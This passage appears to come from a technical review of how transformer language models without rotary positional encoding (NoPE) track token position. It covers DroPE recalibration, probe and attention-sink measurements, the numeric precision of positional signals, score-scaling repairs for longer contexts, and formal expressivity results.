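In December 2025, Gelberg and colleagues introduced DroPE, a method that removes RoPE from a trained model altogether. The model then continues training for a while at its original context length, a phase they call recalibration. Their main aim was to let models handle longer texts, but the method also tests whether the causal mask can replace RoPE in a model that was first trained with both.

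| Model | Training after removing RoPE | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters, first trained on 14 billion tokens | 2 billion tokens | Matches the perplexity of a RoPE model trained on 16 billion tokens |
| SmolLM-360M, first trained on 600 billion tokens | 30, 60 or 120 billion tokens | Recovers over 95% of benchmark performance within 5 billion tokens and exceeds the original after the longest run |
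| SmolLM-1.7B | 20 billion tokens | Averages 21.5 on three long-text tasks, against 18.5 for the best version that kept RoPE |
| Llama2-7B | 20 billion tokens | Averages 26.1 on the same tasks, against 21.9 |

For SmolLM-360M, they also normalised queries and keys to keep training stable. The half-billion-parameter DroPE model did better than a NoPE model of the same size trained from scratch on 16 billion tokens. NoPE's usual disadvantage therefore seems to come from difficulty in learning to use position rather than from a limit on what the architecture can represent.

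The need for recalibration suggests that the original models depended on the rotation and could not simply use an implicit signal instead. For example, once the rotation is removed, a head that used RoPE to attend to the previous token can still do so only if the residual stream contains information about position or order in a form that its queries and keys can use.

But the experiment does not show when that information appeared. The RoPE model may already have had it, or may have learned it during recalibration, which made up an eighth of the half-billion-parameter model's training. Perplexity and benchmark scores can't distinguish these possibilities, but probing the same model before the removal, immediately afterwards and at intervals during recalibration would help. Good scores also don't show whether the recalibrated model uses an absolute index, because order and distance might be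 enough for the same tasks.

A model's behaviour on texts longer than those in its training might indicate whether it uses an exact index or only order. A model that relies on an exact index should have trouble at indices that didn't occur in training, while one that relies on order might continue to work. At twice the training length, the half-billion-parameter DroPE model found between 23% and 42% of the facts hidden in the text, depending on the task, while the unmodified RoPE model found none.

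Dong and colleagues' NoPE version of TinyLlama, also made by removing RoPE, fared worse. After 50 billion more tokens of training, its perplexity was 7.56, against 6.06 for the version that kept RoPE. On texts twice the length used in training, its perplexity rose above 1,000. Their learning rate of 0.00002 may have been too low for the model to adapt fully, and the two groups also used different models and data. Until someone compares the methods on the same model, the results on longer texts don't settle whether a model without RoPE depends on an index.

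### Changing the index without changing order or distance

A more direct test would make the model treat a passage as if it stood elsewhere in the text. The edit can't preserve every distance, because a token's index is one more than its distance from the first token. It can, however, preserve the order of all the later tokens and the distances between them. If $h_t$ is the activation at index $t$ and $p_t$ is the positional vector there, the edit replaces $h_t$ with

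$$h_t' = h_t - p_t + p_{t+s}$$

for every token after the first few, using the same shift $s$ throughout. With $s = 200$, the tokens at indices 300 and 310 would appear to be at 500 and 510. A head that computes distance by subtracting indices would still get 10, since $(310+s)-(300+s) = 10$. A later computation that uses the index itself would get a different number.

The positional vectors should come from the same model. They follow a curve, and adding one fixed vector to every activation could move the activations off it. The shifted indices should also stay within the training length. Otherwise, the model might fail because the vectors are unfamiliar rather than because it uses an absolute index.

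If predictions stayed the same after the shift, the model might depend only on order and distance, but it might also not use the positional vectors, or recover the true index in later layers. Shifting only the second half of a passage would help distinguish these explanations, because it changes the encoded distances between the two halves. A model that relies on those distances should make worse predictions. The test would be clearest in a NoPE model, since in a RoPE model the rotation would still provide the true distances.

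| Change | Index | Order | Distances between later tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffling the earlier words | Same at the point of prediction | Changed | Changed |
| Shifting all later positional vectors | Changed | Same | Same |
| Shifting only the second half of a passage | Changed in that half | Same | Changed between the halves |
| Stretching the positional vectors | Changed | Same | Changed |

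Gurnee and colleagues have used this kind of substitution to move line breaks in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A token's index has no such obvious effect on ordinary text, so one could train a small NoPE model on text in which a special symbol always follows the 100th token, and then check whether the substitution moves the symbol.

Dong and colleagues came close to the proposed test with a method for extending the context of NoPE models, which stretches the positional vectors instead of shifting them. At the fourth layer, they left the first four tokens alone and gave each later token the vector from about half its index, so the token at index 2,000 received roughly the vector for index 1,000. They also made these vectors 10% longer. On books, the results for the model trained with 2,048-token inputs were:

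| Input length | Perplexity, unmodified | Perplexity, stretched vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 tokens | 11.92 | 13.54 |
| 4,096 tokens | over 1,000 | 15.58 |

The improvement at 4,096 tokens is strong evidence that the positional vectors affect predictions. The small loss at 2,048 tokens is more relevant to whether the model uses an absolute index, because it still predicted fairly well when most of its encoded indices were wrong by half. A NoPE model trained from scratch gave similar results with a slightly different stretch and shorter vectors. Its perplexity rose from 29.0 to 32.8 at 2,048 tokens and fell from 110.7 to 29.5 at 4,096.

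Stretching halves the encoded distances as well as the indices, so the small loss suggests, if anything, that the model tolerated errors in both, not that it ignores the index and uses distance. Dong and colleagues found that the stretch weakened with depth, so later layers may have repaired some of the damage. Replacing the stretched vectors with shifted ones, and measuring how much of the shift remains at each layer, would test the index separately from distance.

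## How precision falls as the context grows

All the proposed signals become less precise later in a text. A signal with a constant relative error of 5% is off by 5 tokens at index 100 and by 50 at index 1,000, and other signals lose precision faster or slower than that. The papers behind these mechanisms mostly give formulas without an expected error in tokens, so we calculated the error estimates in this section from those formulas.

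### Rounding the marker's share

In Kazemnejad and colleagues' construction, a head that attends evenly gives the BOS token a share of $1/n$ at index $n$. Neighbouring tokens then differ by

$$\frac1n - \frac1{n+1} = \frac{1}{n(n+1)},$$

which is 0.009 at index 10 and about one millionth at index 1,000. Exact arithmetic would preserve even the smaller difference, but many models store activations in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps eight significant binary digits. Between 1/256 and 1/128, the numbers it can represent are 1/32,768 apart. The difference between neighbours drops below that spacing at index 181, and the first two tokens to receive the same value are those at indices 190 and 191. At index 1,000, about eight neighbouring tokens share each value, and at index 10,000 about 48 do. The relative error therefore stays below 1%.

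This calculation assumes that the signal is stored alone in one component of the residual stream. If the head instead adds $1/n$ to a component that already holds the number 1, the spacing between representable values widens to 1/128. Tokens 14 and 15 then get the same value, and from index 256 on the signal is rounded away entirely. With 32-bit numbers, neighbouring tokens would stay distinct up to about index 12 million if the signal were stored separately. A model could also reduce the loss by spreading the signal over several components whose rounding errors differ.

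### Heads that favour the marker

A head need not attend evenly. If it gives the first token a score that is higher than every other token's by $b$, the first token's share is

$$s(n) = \frac{e^b}{e^b + n - 1} .$$

A given percentage change in $n$ changes this share most when $n$ is close to $e^b$. Take $b = \ln 100$, and suppose that interference from everything else in the residual stream lets later layers read the share only to within 0.01.

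| Index $n$ | Share of first token | Drop at the next token | Resulting error in the index | Error for a head that attends evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.917 | 0.0083 | 1.2 tokens | 1 token |
| 101 | 0.500 | 0.0025 | 4 tokens | 102 tokens |
| 1,000 | 0.091 | 0.00008 | 121 tokens | unreadable |

The relative error of this head is about 12% at index 10, 4% at index 101 and 12% at index 1,000. Several heads with different values of $b$ could together cover a much longer text. With five heads whose $e^b$ is 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, every index between 10 and 10,000 is within a factor of 3.2 of one of these values. Reading the best-placed head to within 0.01 gives a relative error of about 4–5.5% throughout, which is 4 tokens at index 100 and 400 at index 10,000. The largest value of $e^b$ requires a score advantage of only 9.2. No one seems to have looked for such a set of heads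 in a trained model.

Real scores also depend on the words. If the other tokens' scores vary independently around their mean with a standard deviation of 1, the softmax denominator fluctuates by about $1.3/\sqrt n$ of its size. The resulting error is 13 tokens at index 100 and 41 at index 1,000, so the relative error falls as the text grows. Scores in real text are not independent, because a change of topic can raise or lower many of them together, which would make the estimate worse.

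### Estimating position from variance

The variance signal has a different weakness, which is that a layer can only estimate the variance from the components of a single vector. In Chi and colleagues' model, each component of the first attention output has a variance proportional to $1/m$ at index $m$. An estimate from $d$ independent components has a relative standard error of $\sqrt{2/d}$, which is 5.1% for $d = 768$. Since the variance is inversely proportional to the index, the index estimate has the same relative error, or about 51 tokens at index 1,000. With $d = 4096$, the error would fall to about 22 tokens.

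The residual connection makes matters worse. It adds the token's own embedding, whose variance is the same at every index, and with Chi and colleagues' settings the two variances are equal at index 236. If a layer estimates the index from the variance of the sum, the relative error becomes

$$5.1\% \times \left(1 + \frac{m}{236}\right),$$

which is 7% at index 100 but 27% at index 1,000, or about 270 tokens. Layer normalisation then fixes the overall variance, so later layers have to rely on the smaller differences between components. Repeated words add a further floor. If repetition keeps the relative variance from falling below 0.0025, as one word making up 5% of the text would, then even before the embedding is added the error at index 1,000 is about 18%.

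Chi and colleagues point out that the variance levels off for later tokens, and warn that a model without positional encoding may struggle to infer position in extremely long inputs.

### Measurements within the training length

Haviv and colleagues plotted the predictions of their most accurate probe on a trained NoPE model against the true index. The predictions were close near the start of the sequence and more scattered further on. Every mechanism above predicts this pattern, so telling them apart would require measuring how the error grows with the index. On a plot of log error against log index, a constant relative error gives a slope of 1, an evenly attending head read with fixed noise gives a slope of 2, and independent variation in the scores gives a slope of one half. The last few hundred positions would have to be left out, because a probe that can't predict an index above 1,023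 can't overestimate by much there.

No study seems to report a probe's error in predicting the token index in RoPE decoders at thousands of tokens. The probe that Enouen and Galhotra used on long-context models predicted place in a list, not the token index. The nearest substitute is position leakage, which Ruscio and colleagues measured separately for early and late queries in 256-token passages. It falls steeply from early to late queries in all three models. The last column gives our calculation for an idealised attention head that gives one score to the first token and another to all the rest.

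| Index of query | Llama-3.2-3B | Mistral-7B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Idealised head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 0.296 | 0.313 | 0.254 | 0.429 |
| 6–12 | 0.080 | 0.070 | 0.065 | 0.087 |
| 13–25 | 0.032 | 0.036 | 0.027 | 0.043 |
| 26–50 | 0.016 | 0.017 | 0.016 | 0.022 |
| 51–100 | 0.011 | 0.012 | 0.011 | 0.012 |
| 101–200 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| 201–256 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.003 |

The fall in leakage from 0.296 to 0.003 need not mean a hundredfold loss of precision, because the idealised head has nearly the same profile even though its scores are the same for every token after the first. Its leakage falls because the first token makes up a smaller fraction of the visible pairs as the query moves along. This calculation assumes a separate regression for each group of queries, with all pairs weighted equally. The match is closer than expected, since scores in real heads vary for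 many other reasons, which would lower the leakage. Some other effect of position probably offsets that reduction for the later queries.

Conversely, a probe can make no errors even when leakage is zero. This would happen if every residual stream contained the exact index in one component and no head read that component. Leakage is a share of the variance in attention scores, so it also falls whenever the words or the distances cause more variation.

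Ruscio and colleagues also measured leakage at sixteen text lengths from 56 to 768 tokens, using the first four layers and heads of Llama-3.2-1B. Average leakage was flat up to 80 tokens and then fell as $N^{-0.52}$, where $N$ is the text length, or by about 30% with each doubling. The idealised head's leakage over a whole text is $3/(N+2)$, which nearly halves with each doubling and has no flat part, so treating the first token differently doesn't fully explain the measurements. Ruscio and colleagues attribute the decline to the softmax denominator, which approaches a limit as the text grows, but leakage is defined on scores that the denominator of the same layer can't affect. The exponent of about one half is also not an error rate for the index.

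### Past the training length

Precision declines gradually within the training length, but beyond it the index can become unreadable almost at once. In *SWAN-GPT*, Puvvada, Ladhak and colleagues (2025) trained a NoPE model on sequences of 1,024 tokens and probed it on sequences of 2,048. They trained several probes, each on tokens from a different stretch of the input. The probes trained within the first 1,024 tokens predicted indices well outside their own stretches, but they all failed past the 1,024th token. Since the probes had seen different data, the failure must come from the model's activations.

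The raw signals change too smoothly to explain a sudden break by themselves. From index 1,024 to index 1,025, a share of $1/n$ falls by only about one part in a thousand, and the variance of an average changes just as smoothly. Learned layers turn these signals into a usable index, and nothing in training constrains what they do with a share slightly smaller than any in the training data. Attention in the sixth layer also changed. Puvvada and colleagues fed the model tokens in random order, to remove the effect of ordinary grammar, and averaged over all the heads. In sequences of up to 1,024 tokens, the last token attended most to its nearest neighbours. In a sequence of 1,536 tokens, it attended about equally to all of the previous 256. The model had lost track of distance as well as index, as would happen if it computed distance by subtracting indices.

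Dong and colleagues saw the same kind of failure in positional vectors. In their TinyLlama model without positional encoding, the vectors changed rapidly after the 2,048th token and no longer resembled any from the training range. Attention to the first tokens collapsed at the same point. They then used inputs twice the training length to test two RoPE models and a NoPE model trained from scratch.

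| Model | Training length | Perplexity at that length | Perplexity at twice the length | Attention sink within the length | Sink at 1.5–2 times the length | Sink expected from dilution alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 8,192 | 6.74 | over 1,000 | 0.467 | 0.005 | 0.16 |
| Yi-9B | 4,096 | 7.08 | 102.58 | 0.68 | 0.056 | 0.35 |
| NoPE, from scratch | 2,048 | 11.75 | 351.49 | 0.17 | 0.0006 | 0.03 |

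A sink should weaken somewhat in a longer text, because attention is divided among more tokens. The last column gives our estimate of how much attention the sink would keep if nothing else changed. We assumed that all heads favour the first tokens equally, with the strength that reproduces the average within the training length. A mixture of strong and weak heads would keep more. The measured values are between 6 and 55 times lower than these estimates, so the attention scores must also have changed. In the RoPE models, distances outside the training range could explain the change. The NoPE model has no rotation, so the change must come from its activations.

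Dong and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar positional vectors are the main cause of the rise in perplexity, but the comparison between models only loosely supports this. At twice the training length, the NoPE model's positional vectors had a similarity of 0.71 with those from the training range, compared with 0.24 for Yi-9B, yet its perplexity rose by a factor of 30 and Yi-9B's by a factor of 14.

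The windowed models are better evidence. Only two of the six TinyLlama versions kept a stable perplexity on inputs of 8,192 tokens, the NoPE version with an 80-token window and the RoPE version with a 512-token window. In both, positional vectors beyond the training length stayed similar to those within it. The 80-token version can carry information about the index at most 1,760 tokens from the start, so the vectors of all later tokens had already appeared in training. The NoPE version with a 512-token window can carry that information further, up to 11,264 tokens, but its perplexity rose from 12.86 at 2,048 tokens to 713.51 at 4,096.

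### Repairs that compress the index

Several methods restore a model's performance on longer texts without retraining it, by making late tokens look like earlier ones. One is to multiply all attention scores by a constant $\lambda$ above 1, which is equivalent to lowering the softmax temperature. Wang, Ji and colleagues proposed this for NoPE models in *Length Generalization of Causal Transformers without Position Encoding* (2024). Their 1.1-billion-parameter test model was a close copy of TinyLlama trained without RoPE. It averaged 46.2 on seven standard benchmarks, against 46.1 for the RoPE version, so removing the encoding did not hurt its performance on short texts.

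The effect of $\lambda$ on a head that favours the first token is easy to work out. The score advantage becomes $\lambda b$, and for large $n$ the share is

$$\frac{e^{\lambda b}}{e^{\lambda b} + n} = \frac{e^b}{e^b + n/F}, \qquad F = e^{(\lambda - 1)b} .$$

The token at index $n$ therefore gets the share that used to belong to index $n/F$. Dong and colleagues measured how far scaling stretched the positional vectors of their NoPE model and found a factor of 2.56 for $\lambda = 1.2$ and 4.30 for $\lambda = 1.3$. The formula gives these factors when $b$ is 4.7 and 4.9, so a single strength of preference, with $e^b$ around 120, fits both. A model that read its index from the first token's share would behave this way, though two measurements can't prove the account. Scaling only the scores that involve the first tokens stretched the vectors almost as much for both values of $\lambda$, by a factor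 of 4.10 for $\lambda = 1.3$.

The repairs had the following effects on perplexity for books. All the models had a training length of 2,048 tokens.

| Model and change | 2,048 tokens | 4,096 | 6,144 | 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NoPE, unmodified | 11.92 | over 1,000 | over 1,000 | over 1,000 |
| NoPE, scores × 1.2 | 17.03 | 17.05 | 54.26 | over 1,000 |
| NoPE, scores × 1.3 | 32.07 | 43.84 | 51.50 | 46.59 |
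| NoPE, positional vectors stretched fivefold | 28.15 | 47.65 | 49.79 | 73.79 |
| NoPE with 512-token window, unmodified | 12.86 | 713.51 | 660.30 | 660.51 |
| The same, window × 4 and scores × 1.2 | 17.23 | 31.66 | 29.27 | 29.30 |
| RoPE, slower rotation | 10.17 | 10.45 | 11.28 | 28.58 |

In the NoPE model, the changes that reach furthest also do the most harm at the original length. Some harm is expected, because a range of positional vectors that used to cover 2,048 tokens now has to cover several times as many, which makes neighbouring tokens harder to separate. But multiplying the scores also sharpens heads that have nothing to do with position. And with $\lambda = 1.2$, the NoPE model that Dong and colleagues trained from scratch got no worse at the original length. Its perplexity stayed at 29.0 at 2,048 tokens and fell from 110.7 to 27.3 at 4,096.

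The last row of the table shows dynamic NTK, a method that slows RoPE's rotations as the input gets longer. It doesn't change the mask or the scores' scale, but it stretched the positional vectors in the residual stream by a factor of 2.05 at twice the training length and 3.75 at four times. If these vectors came from the mask alone, slowing the rotation should not stretch them. The rotation evidently contributes to the index in this RoPE model, even though it doesn't act directly on the residual stream.

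To keep the first token's share of attention constant, $\lambda b$ has to grow with $\ln n$, so no single value of $\lambda$ works at every length. Puvvada and colleagues tested scaling factors in SWAN, a hybrid that alternates global NoPE layers with windowed RoPE layers. They divided 200 documents of at least 32,000 tokens into stretches of 128 tokens and searched for the factor that gave the lowest perplexity in each stretch. The best factors followed a logarithmic curve. With this scaling, the model's score for finding a fact hidden in the text rose from 0.171 to 0.957 at 8,000 tokens and from 0.005 to 0.907 at 16,000. However, a head that attends to any one token among $n$ others needs the same growing advantage for that token, so the logarithmic curve doesn't prove that SWAN counts from a marker.

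### What fixed precision rules out

If the weights and number format stay fixed while the text grows without limit, a vector has only finitely many possible values, so it can't encode every index. The formal results are much stronger, and under these conditions a NoPE model can't even compute whether the index is odd or even.

Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud (2026), in *A Compositional Theory of Causally Masked Transformers*, analyse a NoPE decoder that computes each softmax sum from left to right in floating-point arithmetic. For each possible query, a head's memory of the prefix is then two running totals, the numerator and the denominator, each with finitely many possible values. Nowak and colleagues prove that such a model can't count modulo any number, however many layers and heads it has.

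Floating-point addition can absorb small terms. If a head attends evenly and adds up its denominator in bfloat16, the total rises by 1 per token until it reaches 256. The next sum, 257, lies halfway between two representable numbers and rounds back to 256. The total stays at 256 from then on, so BOS keeps a share of 1/256 for the rest of the text. In 32-bit arithmetic, which most implementations use for these sums, the same thing happens at 16,777,216. A probe that finds an index within 1,024 tokens therefore doesn't conflict with the theorem, which applies to a single set of weights that must work at every length.

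*Disentangling the Expressivity of RoPE* (Jerad, Svete and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of analysis to rotary encoding. It starts from an earlier result on NoPE models with slightly different arithmetic, in which the order of additions doesn't matter. Such models can only check whether something occurred earlier in the text, and combine and nest such checks. The paper proves that rotations that repeat exactly after a whole number of tokens add one further ability, which is to determine a token's index modulo that number. A head does this by comparing the current token's rotation with the fixed rotation of BOS.

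Reading the index this way need not become less precise as length grows. Rotations with periods of 7, 11 and 13 tokens, for example, would together identify each of 1,001 positions exactly before the pattern repeated. But conventional rotations do not repeat, and for these Jerad and colleagues show only that a head can look back a fixed number of tokens, provided the intended token's score stays far enough above the others. When they trained models on artificial languages, those with repeating rotations generalised to longer strings in tasks such as checking for even length. Conventional RoPE failed at two such tasks with all seven settings they tried. It usually beat NoPE when the answer depended on the immediately preceding symbol, but did worse when the model had to find something at any distance.

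### Hybrids that measure distance instead

Hybrid models such as SWAN seem to avoid the loss of precision by not tracking the index. Puvvada and colleagues applied their position probes to SWAN's NoPE layers and found little information about the index, either within or beyond the training length. SWAN's attention pattern and predictive accuracy stayed the same past 1,024 tokens, up to the 4,096 tokens they tested. A version with one billion parameters also did better on ordinary tasks than a RoPE model of the same size, averaging 51.4% against 49.5% on eight benchmarks.

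Dawes, Alonso and colleagues (2026) explain what such layers might use instead in *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention*. They start from the similarity between neighbouring averages that Zuo and colleagues described. If a layer averages over the whole prefix, the outputs at indices $i$ and $i-d$ have a cosine similarity of roughly $\sqrt{(i-d)/i}$. For two tokens ten places apart, that is 0.95 at index 100, 0.995 at index 1,000 and 0.9994 at index 8,000, so the similarity barely distinguishes a neighbour from a token ten places away as the context grows. If the layer instead averages over a window of $w$ tokens, the similarity is $1 - d/w$ within the window and zero beyond it. With $w = 128$, two tokens ten places apart have a similarity of 0.92 wherever they are in the text.

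Dawes and colleagues at Zyphra confirmed this in untrained networks on sequences of about 8,000 tokens, far longer than Zuo and colleagues' inputs. In the network that averages over everything, late outputs were too similar to resolve most distances, while the windowed network had the same profile at every index. They then trained hybrids of 120 and 350 million parameters with windows from 64 to 4,096 tokens. Training strengthened the preference for nearby tokens. This preference was stronger with smaller windows and also appeared in the scores of the NoPE layers. The models with smaller windows also predicted text better, but this is only suggestive because changing the window changes much else besides the distance signal.

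Enouen and Galhotra report a result that is hard to reconcile with the claim that hybrids keep no index. Their hybrid also confines RoPE to its windowed layers, yet a linear probe on it recovered the positions of most items in a list. The objects were in random order, so the probe can't have relied on their identities. A short list near the start of a prompt may be a special case, because relative distances from a recognisable beginning are enough to order it. Puvvada and colleagues' probes covered a thousand tokens and more of ordinary text, where no such landmark is close by. Moving the same list to the 5,000th or the 20,000th token would test whether a probe can still recover its order far from the start of the text.
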